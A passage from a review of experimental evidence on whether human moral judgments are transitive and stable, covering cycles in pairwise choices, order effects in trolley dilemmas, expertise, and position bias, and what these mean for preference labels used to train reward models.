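Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, asked 28 people to choose the worse of two moral violations, over many trials. The violations came from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the values people draw on when they judge right and wrong. Wasson and colleagues later built a similar task for language models, with the same seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. These principles can be paired in 21 ways. Each violation in the later task is a one-sentence scene, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows (physical care), a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness), or a former US general saying in public that he would never buy an American product (loyalty).

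Every participant's choices fitted both weak stochastic transitivity and a random utility model. A stricter model, in which people follow one ranking and rarely depart from it, fitted poorly. According to Wasson and colleagues, most participants ranked violations of physical care highest and disloyalty lowest, but their rankings otherwise differed a great deal.

Weak stochastic transitivity is much harder to satisfy with seven options than with three. A pattern of preferences chosen at random would usually satisfy it with three options, but Wasson and colleagues point out that only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns for seven options (0.24%) are transitive. Someone with strong preferences that followed no ranking would almost certainly violate it.

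But the participants' choices were noisy, which makes cycles hard to detect. Suppose someone has a real cycle, follows it 60% of the time, and answers each pair 20 times, as Tversky's students did. The expected result on each pair is 12 choices to 8, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The test would therefore rarely detect the cycle, and a random utility model would fit the person's underlying choice rates exactly. A Bayesian comparison of the models offers somewhat better evidence, because it penalises a model for being able to fit almost any data. The comparison favoured the random utility model, which suggests that people's moral rankings are transitive but vary from one occasion to the next.

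A sample of 28 people is also small for ruling out a minority with cycles. If one person in ten had cycles, even a perfect test would find none in a sample this size about one time in twenty. A test that detected only half of the people with cycles would find none equally often if one person in five had them.

Another problem is that the choice rates pool answers across different items. Wasson and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of such pooling, and they show that it can make choices look more orderly than they are. If someone's judgments form a cycle with one set of scenes and the reverse cycle with another, the averages are 50% on every pair, which fits both transitive models. Pooling can hide violations of the random utility model but can't create them. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the answers of language models, most of the models passed tests that they had often failed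 on single sets of scenes. The result for the 28 people is therefore mainly about principles, such as whether cruelty is worse than disloyalty, while an annotator compares particular acts.

Huang's (2024) dissertation, *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, also concludes that human moral preferences "largely satisfy transitivity". Regenwetter supervised the dissertation, so it comes from the same research group and adds little independent support.

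### Trading civilians against soldiers

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) used a dilemma that allows compromise. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians will die. If A bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner. Killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers, and killing fewer would save some. For this scenario, participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right from a list of five.

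The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and gave each of them 21 scenarios in random order. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Each person then went through the 21 scenarios again with one fact changed: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. (Half the time, roughly, the changed version came first.)

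These choices are not pairwise comparisons, so the researchers tested them with a rule from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Let c be the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. If S soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves r of them, the available outcomes lie on the line

$$s + r\,c = S$$

Choosing x reveals that x is at least as right as every outcome on or below the line, and more right than every outcome below it. Chains of such choices reveal further preferences. GARP forbids a chain from turning back on itself:

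$$\text{if } x_1 \succsim x_2 \succsim \dots \succsim x_n, \text{ then not } x_n \succ x_1$$

Here A ≿ B means that a choice revealed outcome A to be at least as right as outcome B, and A ≻ B means that a choice revealed A to be more right.

Two of the scenarios show what a violation looks like. Write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions:

- With 6 million soldiers at risk and 1.5 saved per civilian, the list includes (0, 6) and (1, 4). Someone chooses (0, 6).
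- With 7 million soldiers at risk and 3.5 saved per civilian, the list includes (0, 7) and (1, 3). The same person chooses (1, 3).

Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), the choice of (0, 6) over (1, 4) implies that (0, 6) is better than (1, 3). But (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), so the choice of (1, 3) over (0, 7) implies that (1, 3) is better than (0, 6). This person sacrificed every civilian when each death saved few soldiers, but not when each death saved many.

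Most violations are less obvious than this, and a person can commit up to 152 of them over the 21 scenarios. Guzmán and colleagues compared their participants with several kinds of simulated chooser. These are the results for the original version of the dilemma:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised at least once | 59% | 92% | 0 |
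| Random choosers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Choosers who draw each answer from the group's answers to that scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent choosers with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations.

The 71% figure slightly overstates people's consistency, because about 31% of participants gave the same extreme answer in all 21 scenarios, always sparing every civilian or always saving every soldier, and so could not violate the axiom. The 59% figure for participants who compromised is more informative. It is still far above chance and higher than the rate for simulated choosers who made a single error.

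Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people must be weighing the two groups' lives against each other, because no inflexible rule could produce compromises this consistent, but at least one simple rule could. Someone who always picks the midpoint spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. That is the outcome with the largest product of c and s, so apart from rounding, this person would never violate GARP. The participants as a group didn't follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But satisfying GARP doesn't show how any particular person reached their answers.

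The test also assumes that preferences have the smooth, balanced shape economists usually expect, so someone with an unusual but transitive ranking could fail it.

The consistency held only within one version of the story. When the researchers changed who was willing to take part in the war, 78% of participants changed at least some of their answers. On a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for both groups, the estimated weight on civilians' lives was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. A single score could represent most of these people's judgments if it depended on the whole situation and not just the number of deaths.

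### Small steps in health rationing

Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, tried to produce cycles. They recruited 82 people, mostly students, at University College London and asked which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. Each group had a size and a level of health without treatment, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Treatment would restore everyone in the group to perfect health. Participants made 16 different choices three times each, in random order. The researchers excluded three people who mostly chose to treat a smaller group with milder conditions over a larger group that was worse off.

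Five of the groups form a sequence:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 27 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Health without treatment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gain per patient | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Total gain | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.55 | 2.64 |

From A to E, the groups get smaller, the patients get sicker and the total gain rises slightly. Someone who wants to help the worst off, or to do the most good in total, should therefore prefer the later group in every pair. Someone who wants to treat as many people as possible should always prefer the earlier group. Each of these three aims gives a consistent ranking of the groups.

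The similarity heuristic gives a different result. A and B differ by only 0.04 in health but by 21 patients, so a person who ignores small differences in health treats A. For the same reason, that person chooses B over C and C over D. The difference in health is harder to ignore between A and C, or A and D, so a person who cares about the worse off may switch to the sicker group, which completes a cycle.

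The next table gives the percentage of the 79 remaining participants who preferred the group in the row to the group in the column, meaning that they chose it at least two times out of three:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 42% | 32% | 23% |
| B | | 54% | 24% | 30% |
| C | | | 52% | 24% |
| D | | | | 38% |

Majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but also C to A, D to A and D to B. Voting on pairs therefore produces three cycles: A-B-C, B-C-D and A-B-C-D. Most people preferred E to D, and the researchers suggest that 15 patients and 12 patients also seem similar, so the heuristic no longer determines the choice.

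A population in which every person had a consistent ranking could have produced these majority cycles, because all ten percentages satisfy the triangle inequality. The evidence for cycles within individuals comes from each person's own choices. Of the 79 participants, 47 (59.5%) had no cycle among the five groups, 28 (35.4%) had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, and 4 (5.1%) had other cycles. Someone tossing a coin for each preference would avoid every cycle only 12% of the time, so most participants were fairly consistent.

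Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that the 28 can't be the result of slips, because slips would produce both kinds of cycle equally often. But slips can favour one kind, since people make more mistakes when two options are close. Suppose someone wants to help the worse off but can't tell neighbouring groups apart. They choose at random between A and B and between B and C, and choose wrongly between A and C one time in ten. They will show the predicted cycle 22.5% of the time and the reverse cycle 2.5% of the time, a ratio of nine to one, compared with the observed ratio of seven to one.

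But indifference between neighbours doesn't explain how often people chose the larger group. When the researchers matched each participant to the rule that best fitted their choices, 35.4% mostly helped the worse off and 12.7% mostly helped the greater number. If the rest had chosen between A and B at random, about 39% of all participants would have chosen A. 58% did, so many of the rest seem to have preferred A to B.

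Participants' explanations also suggest this. When asked to explain their choice between A and B, 40.5% mentioned the small difference in health. One wrote that "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". Nobody gave this kind of reason when choosing between 50 patients at 0.80 and 10 patients at 0.05, a much larger difference in health. In that choice, 86% preferred to treat the 10 patients close to death, even though treating the other 50 would have produced a slightly larger total gain. Nearly half of all participants chose the healthier group when comparing A and B but the sicker group in this second choice.

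The similarity heuristic was the best-fitting rule for 41.8% of participants, and it matched 78.5% of their choices. The researchers allowed two versions of the rule, which differed in which groups counted as similar, and this made it somewhat easier for the rule to fit. When they allowed only one version, the share fell to 36.7%. The way the options were displayed probably affected choices too. The number of patients appeared in much larger type than the health scores, and participants saw each group's starting and final health but not the gain as a number.

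### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict is about what counts as a violation. Voorhoeve and colleagues counted a person as having a preference if they chose one group two times out of three. In the tests on the 28 people, answers count as a violation only if a transitive person couldn't plausibly have given them. Suppose a participant in the health experiment chose A over B, B over C and C over A on all three occasions. Someone who ranks the groups C, A, B, and always follows that ranking except when choosing at random between B and C, would give the same nine answers one time in eight. At the usual 5% threshold, those answers alone couldn't reject weak stochastic transitivity. The health experiment is convincing evidence about the group, but three repetitions are too few to tell which participants have real cycles.

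A difference in standards is probably not the whole explanation. If 35% of the people who compared kinds of wrong had similar cycles, finding none among 28 people would be unlikely unless the test missed more than 70% of those who had them.

The options also differed, because cruelty to an animal and disloyalty to one's country have no shared scale on which they are nearly equal, so there is no small difference to ignore. Some of these comparisons are also easy. In every set of scenes that Wasson and colleagues used, raters had judged the violation of physical care to be more serious than the disloyal act. A person can rank acts by how bad each seems overall and make mistakes when two seem about equally bad. Their choices would then be transitive but noisy.

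The health experiment lets us check this explanation on the same people. As well as the A-to-E sequence, it included five pairs in which the groups differed widely in both size and health. Voorhoeve and colleagues report that 66% of participants helped the worse off in all five. Many of the people who were inconsistent over the small steps of the sequence were consistent across these pairs.

Trading harm against numbers does not always produce cycles. In the wartime dilemma, people made this trade in steps of a million lives, and few contradicted themselves. One reason may be that they usually saw the whole range of outcomes at once, including both extremes. Only six of the 21 scenarios offered just two outcomes, and those two were the extremes. Nobody had to choose between two neighbouring compromises in isolation, which is where the similarity heuristic would have the most influence. Both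 quantities were also numbers of lives, so participants had no unfamiliar scale to interpret.

So cycles are most likely when people see two options at a time, when the options are close on one dimension but not on another, and when small differences add up along a sequence. This fits all three experiments, but no experiment has varied these features separately. A simple test would be to show the five groups of patients to some new participants as a single list and to others in pairs.

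### Other evidence from moral and fairness judgments

Most research on the similarity heuristic concerns gambles and other choices that affect only the person choosing. Voorhoeve and colleagues knew of only two earlier exceptions. One was Tversky's experiment on college applicants, which fits the heuristic because the applicants differed by small steps in ability. The other was a 1982 experiment on judgments of fairness by the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

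They also think the heuristic could explain some puzzling results from health surveys. In 1997, a large majority of senior Canadian health professionals preferred to give 20 extra years of life to each of 500 cancer patients rather than one extra year to each of 10,000. Both options add 10,000 years in total. Other researchers found that people would rather give 50 years to each of two people than one year to each of 100. If one more year seems much the same as none, people using the heuristic would choose the smaller group. But if they compare both the size of the benefit and the number of patients, the options differ on both, and the heuristic wouldn't settle the choice. Neither result is a cycle, so they offer only indirect support.

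Other experiments find a different kind of inconsistency. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report that people can rank two killings one way when they judge them separately and the opposite way when they see them together. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports similar reversals. Its participants gave more weight to numbers when they judged treatments side by side and more to qualitative information when they judged them separately. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, find that adding a third, clearly inferior option can change which of the original two options people choose.

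None of these results shows that people's pairwise choices form a cycle, because a person could rank all killings consistently within each task but differently across tasks. The results do count against the idea that people consult a fixed moral ranking when they choose. Both studies of reversals between tasks conclude that people construct at least some moral preferences as they choose, which would also explain why small changes in the set of options affect their choices so much.

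### Moral comparisons collected for AI

No one appears to have published a count of cycles in the moral comparisons that developers or researchers have collected to train AI systems. Most of this data could not provide one, because annotators rarely judge all three pairs in a triple.

The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues is an exception. Its participants judged every possible pair, so anyone with the individual records could count each person's circular triads. But they judged each pair only once, so the count would include cycles caused by mistakes as well as real ones.

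The survey's design also makes cycles like those in the health experiment unlikely, because age, drinking and health each took only two values. In the additive difference model, cycles arise because a large difference on some dimension counts for more, or less, than the small differences that make it up. With only two ages, there is only one possible difference in age. It adds a fixed amount w in favour of one patient, whatever the shape of φ, and the same is true of drinking and health. Each patient's score is then just the sum of these amounts:

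$$v(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i) = u(x) - u(y)$$

Here x_i is 1 if patient x has the preferred value on dimension i and 0 otherwise. A person who follows this model must have transitive preferences in the kidney survey, even if their choices would form a cycle among patients aged 30, 35, 40 and 45. Finding few cycles in data like these would therefore be weak evidence that people's moral comparisons are transitive when harms, benefits or numbers of people vary by degrees.

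## Does the order of the cases change moral judgments?

A person whose ranking is consistent at any one moment can still give conflicting labels if judging one case changes how they judge the next. This carry-over effect is separate from position bias within a single pair.

Researchers usually test for order effects by giving two groups the same two dilemmas in opposite orders. They assign people to the groups at random, so if the groups judge a case differently, the likely reason is that one group had already seen the other case. The difference is also the minimum share of people affected by the order. If 60% of one group approve of an action and 40% of the other do, at least 20% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The true figure may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

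Most of these experiments use two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills that person. Most people approve of acting in Switch and disapprove in Push, although both cases trade one life for five. (Some experiments use three people instead of five.)

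### Disapproval carries over more than approval

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier experiments the order of the cases changed judgments of Switch but had almost no effect on judgments of Push. In one experiment from 2008, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged Switch first, but only 78% did when they had just judged Push. Acceptance of Push was 48% in one order and 46% in the other.

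To test the pattern, they gave 50 people at the University of Göttingen five dilemmas that led from Push to Switch in small steps. In the second, a button opens a trapdoor under the person on the bridge. In the third, the bystander diverts a train with one person inside into the path of the runaway train, and in the fourth, an empty train that runs someone over on the way. Half the participants started with Push and half with Switch. A separate group of 100 students judged one case each. Everyone rated whether the bystander should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely):

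| Average rating | Push | Trapdoor | Occupied train | Empty train | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each case judged alone | 1.95 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Switch first, Push last | 2.16 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| Push first, Switch last | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave much the same ratings as people who saw only one case. People who started with Push rejected all five actions, including the one that most people approve of. Of the 20 who opposed pushing, only three approved of diverting the trolley when they reached Switch. Among those who started with Switch, 17 approved of diverting the trolley, but 11 of them disapproved of pushing when they reached Push.

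Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the small steps made the effect unusually strong, because no case looked fundamentally different from the one before. When a later experiment put Push directly before Switch, the average rating of Switch fell by 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 in the experiment with small steps. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is only weak evidence for their explanation.

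### Does expertise help?

Philosophers have a standard reply to findings like these. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls it the expertise defence. Nearly all the early experiments tested laypeople, so it doesn't follow that trained philosophers are equally unreliable. Whether they are matters for data collection too, since hiring experts is an obvious way to try to get better moral labels.

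Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the defence by giving the same cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They counted how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating on a seven-point scale:

| Share rating the two cases equally | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
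| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People more often rate Push and Switch equally when Push comes first, because they then lower their rating of Switch to match. The order effect was about the same size in every group. Two other kinds of case gave similar results. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

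The philosophers may have answered carelessly or had no settled opinion. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to test expertise under favorable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a version of Push with a trapdoor.

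Overall, 24% of people rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. With the trapdoor version, the figures were 46% and 70%. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of diverting the trolley was 3.2 (slightly good) when people judged it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they judged it second. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, but the change was statistically significant, so approval can also carry over slightly to the second case.

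Philosophers and non-philosophers showed order effects of about the same size. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took and reduced equal ratings from 54% to 39%, but they didn't make the answers depend any less on the order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the cases, had expertise in them or already held a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these increases could be due to chance.

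Only 2% of participants rated diverting the trolley as worse than pushing or dropping someone, so the order rarely reversed how people ranked the two cases. But it often determined whether they saw a moral difference between them.

The same experiment found carry-over in choices between two options, which are closer to the labels that train a reward model. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, once for a disease and once for a nuclear accident. In one question the outcomes were described by how many people would be saved, and in the other by how many would die. People gamble more often when outcomes are described in deaths, but this difference was smaller for the second question than for the first, as if the first wording still had some influence. Schwitzgebel later estimated that order typically shifted opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points,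 both here and in the trolley cases.

### Do people change their principles too?

Participants in the 2012 experiment also said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It could justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Philosophers seemed to be adjusting a general principle to fit judgments that the order had influenced.

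This result did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or the trapdoor first. The margin of error rules out a difference as large as the original one, but the conditions had changed. Half the participants were told to reflect, half saw a trapdoor instead of a push, and everyone answered the disease and nuclear questions before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers took the survey under conditions close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. There is good evidence that order affects judgments of particular cases, but not that it affects the principles people endorse afterwards.

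### What carries over?

After condemning one killing, people may condemn a similar one because they want to seem consistent. But people who had approved of diverting the trolley should then also feel some pressure to approve of pushing, and they mostly don't.

Another explanation is that Push is upsetting, and the lingering emotion might make people judge the next case more harshly. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested this by having people read an upsetting story before Switch, about either incest or parents who neglected their baby to play a computer game. Neither story affected the rating of Switch, whereas Push lowered it from 4.02 to 3.28. A version of Push in which the victim's death saves nobody had no significant effect either, even though it is at least as cruel. A case in which a doctor kills a healthy person to give their organs to three patients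 did lower the rating, though by less than Push. The earlier case seems to affect the rating of Switch only if it involves sacrificing some lives to save others.

In the same series of experiments, reading Push without rating it changed people's view of Switch as much as rating it did. This also counts against the explanation that people want to seem consistent, because those who only read Push had no earlier answer to match, unless they had judged it privately.

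In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attribute the asymmetry to the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the trolley has two separate effects: it saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side track. If the trolley broke down just after the junction, everyone would live. A person can therefore think of the action either as saving or as killing. In Push, the victim's body stops the trolley, so it is hard to think of the action as saving people without also thinking of the death. Judging Push first can therefore lead someone to see Switch as killing, but judging Switch first doesn't easily lead them to see Push as a simple rescue.

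To test this, they invented a reversed version of Push. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth person further along. A bystander can push the three out of the way, which saves them but lets the train kill the fourth. Here the death happens through the rescue, so people should find it hard to see the action as simply a killing. These are the ratings, from 1 (certainly shouldn't act) to 6 (certainly should):

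| Case | Paired with | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | Reversed Push | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Reversed Push | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push | Reversed Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Reversed Push | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |

Only the rating of Switch changed with the order, shifting towards the rating of whichever case came before it. The upward shift is weaker evidence than the downward one because it was significant only on a one-tailed test. The last two rows count against the emotional explanation, since a lingering bad feeling from Push should have lowered the rating of the reversed version.

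Wiegmann and Waldmann found the same asymmetry in stories about a fire, a shark attack and poisonous fumes, even when the two cases came from different stories. They also tested whether order affects judgments of Switch only because people are less sure about it. Raising the number of people saved to 1,000 moved the ratings of Push close to the middle of the scale and the ratings of Switch closer to the top. If uncertainty explained the effect, order should now have changed the ratings of Push rather than Switch, but it still changed those of Switch.

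However, the causal explanation doesn't easily account for results from a study with teacups. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, first replicated the asymmetry between Push and Switch with 162 people. They then asked 311 others about a toy train that is about to break five cups. In one case, someone can divert the train so that it breaks a single cup, and in the other, someone can stop a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in the trolley cases, but both judgments changed. Diverting the train seemed less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing the cup seemed more acceptable after the diverting case. These results don't fit a theory that predicts an effect in only one direction. They are also further evidence against emotion as the whole explanation, since few people have strong feelings about teacups.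 When the researchers asked 333 other people whether the action broke a household rule against breaking cups, the order made no significant difference.

### When the second judgment moves away from the first

Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, gave people pairs of more realistic cases. In the first study, 199 people decided whether a court should let a hospital patient end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the request, compared with 39 of 101 when it came second. Most people refused the request in the depression case in either order.

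Their second study found the opposite kind of effect. Participants acted as jurors in the trial of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a third. In one case, the captain and mate secretly chose the apprentice. In the other, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. People who had first seen the fairer lottery case judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly, rating its reasonableness at 36.2 out of 100 rather than 51.5. In a third study, 72 of 102 people who saw only the apprentice case convicted the sailors, compared with 90 of 98 who had seen the lottery case first.

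A wish to seem consistent can't explain this, because the second judgment moved away from the first. Two studies also give little support to the idea that the captain case works by making people realise that the sailors could have drawn lots. When a prosecutor simply told participants this, 75 of 100 convicted, hardly more than in the group that saw the apprentice case alone. In the other study, the prosecutor told the story of a real shipwreck whose survivors drew lots. With the story, 37% of participants mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% without it, but convictions rose only from 63% to 68%, which could be chance.

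No current theory explains all these results, so it is difficult to predict whether a judgment will move towards the judgment of an earlier case, move away from it or stay the same.

### Bias or learning?

Two critiques in the philosophy journal *Synthese* question what the experiments with philosophers show. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people may learn something from the first case. If someone notices from Push that diverting the trolley also kills a person, they can reasonably judge Switch more harshly afterwards. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask for judgments only after people had seen both cases. Horne and Livengood add that perception also shows order effects, and we don't take those as a reason to stop trusting perception.

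Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn much from cases they already knew, and that the important question is how large and common the effects are. He also noted that participants had answered the question about double effect after seeing all the cases, so the result for that question met Horne and Livengood's standard. But that result failed to replicate in 2015, which makes this part of his reply rather weak.

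Regina Rini found it puzzling that the order affects philosophers who know the trolley problem, since they should be able to remember and report the answer they have always given. She suggested that some had never formed an opinion, or had opinions that changed between occasions. This would do little harm to philosophy if those people didn't rely on their intuitions about such cases. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers who claimed stable opinions were just as susceptible to the order, which suggests that people are poor judges of how stable their opinions are. Rini answered that participants may not have understood "stable" as she meant it, and may have been reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable.

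An order effect is a problem for label collectors whether it comes from bias or learning. If people learn as they go, their later labels may be better, but they still reflect a different standard from the earlier ones. Horne and Livengood also doubt that one pair of cases has a lasting effect on anyone's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. But a temporary effect is enough to change a label, because the label records what the person thought at the time.

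### What this means for moral labels

The participants in these experiments were students, academics and members of the public, not workers labelling data for an AI company. Most saw only two cases and rated each separately. Applying the results to long sessions of pairwise comparisons therefore involves some guesswork.

The multiple sclerosis case illustrates how case order could affect a reward model, since granting and refusing the request are two options that the model could score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, granting scores 0.50 above refusing in the rulings of people who saw this case first, and 0.46 below refusing in the rulings of people who saw it second. Pooling the two groups gives 100 votes out of 199 for granting and a difference of almost exactly zero. The model would score the two options almost equally, although the two groups had clear and opposite majorities.

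If every worker sees the cases in the same order, their ratings include the order effect. Suppose a company used the Göttingen dilemmas and always started with Push. The average rating of Switch would be about 2.7, and hiring a thousand more workers would only make that estimate more precise. The data would not show that people who saw Switch first would have given it about 4.1. The kidney survey avoided this problem by showing each participant the pairs in random order.

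Carry-over also makes a worker's labels less informative than they seem. If a disturbing case early in a session makes someone harsher for the next hour, all the labels from that hour err in the same direction. Suppose the errors in any two of a worker's n labels have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, those labels are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

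independent ones. With 50 labels and a correlation of just 0.05, that is between 14 and 15. Differences between workers' values create correlations of this kind too, but carry-over adds to them, and the usual loss function treats all 50 labels as independent.

The risk is probably greatest in dedicated moral datasets, where workers judge many similar cases in a row. In general chat data, a worker may answer many unrelated questions between two moral ones. Most of these experiments presented the second case immediately after the first, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain after such a gap. In the Göttingen experiment, the influence of Push lasted through four more cases, but each was another dilemma about killing one person to save three, which may have kept the effect going.

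Carry-over can also make a person's preferences look circular. If someone compares A with B and B with C, sees a case that changes their standards, and then compares A with C, the three answers may form a cycle even though the person had a consistent ranking at every moment. Repeating each question later in the session doesn't fully solve this problem, because under Birnbaum's true and error model, a change of standards would count as random error.

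## Do people choose the same way when a pair is swapped, reworded or repeated?

Carry-over effects occur only when another case came first, but people may also answer differently when the same two options swap positions, the question is reworded, or they are asked again a few days later. A Bradley–Terry model allows for random noise in the answers but assumes that none of these changes affects which option people tend to choose.

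### Swapping the options

In 1977, the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model with a term b for position:

$$P(\text{choose } x,\ x \text{ shown first}) = \sigma\big(u(x)-u(y)+b\big)$$

If b is positive, people favour the option they see first, and if it is negative, the one they see second. Position matters most in close decisions. Suppose b is 0.4. Swapping two equally good options lowers the share who choose x from 60% to 40%. With a score difference of 0.83, as between the light and heavy drinkers in the kidney survey, the share falls from 77% to 61%. With a difference of 3, it falls only from 97% to 93%.

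To measure b, researchers need to show the same pair in both orders. The strength of preference for x is u(x) − u(y) + b when x comes first, and the strength of preference for y is u(y) − u(x) + b when y comes first. Adding the two strengths cancels the scores, so b is half the sum. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applies this calculation to an AI system that compares replies, but few datasets of human preferences allow it.

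In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of chatbot responses. The combined verdicts favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the difference came from pairs in which annotators judged one response only slightly better, as we would expect from position bias. But Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' helpfulness ratings for each response show a similar gap (39.3% against 33.9%), which is consistent with that explanation, although reading a response second might also raise its rating. The dataset has each pair in only one order, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from position bias.

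In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid 75 online workers to compare answers to questions such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. Each worker judged 15 pairs twice, once in each order. Choosing the first answer both times, or the second both times, could reveal a position bias. Koo and colleagues report only the more common of these patterns, which made up 20% of pairs. Tossing a coin would produce each pattern about 25% of the time.

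The 20% figure alone doesn't show how large the bias was. Under Davidson and Beaver's model, if the two answers are independent,

$$\frac{P(\text{first option both times})}{P(\text{second option both times})} = e^{2b}$$

whatever the difference in scores. If workers showed each pattern for 20% of pairs, b would be zero and they would simply have been inconsistent. If the less common pattern made up 10%, b would be about 0.35 in one direction or the other. (For comparison, the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%, which implies a b of about 0.64.)

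*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options reversed. Human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so the order can't have changed many of their verdicts.

These results suggest that human position bias is fairly small, but most of the items did not involve moral choices. Moral dilemmas are often close decisions, which a small bias affects most. Researchers who collect choices about which patient should get a kidney vary the side on which each patient appears, but their main results don't include an estimate of b.

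### Rewording the question

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see two options together, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each option alone. *Moral preference reversals* compared the two in the first three of its six studies, which had 719 participants in total. When people judged the cases separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many others as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the cases together, they rated the indirect killing as worse. The reversal appeared both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both.

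One likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas killing someone directly seems bad on its own. This fits the earlier finding that people give more weight to numbers when they judge medical treatments side by side. A pairwise comparison is a joint evaluation, so a reward model would learn the ranking that gives numbers more weight. But someone using a chatbot normally sees one reply at a time, and might give numbers less weight when judging it.

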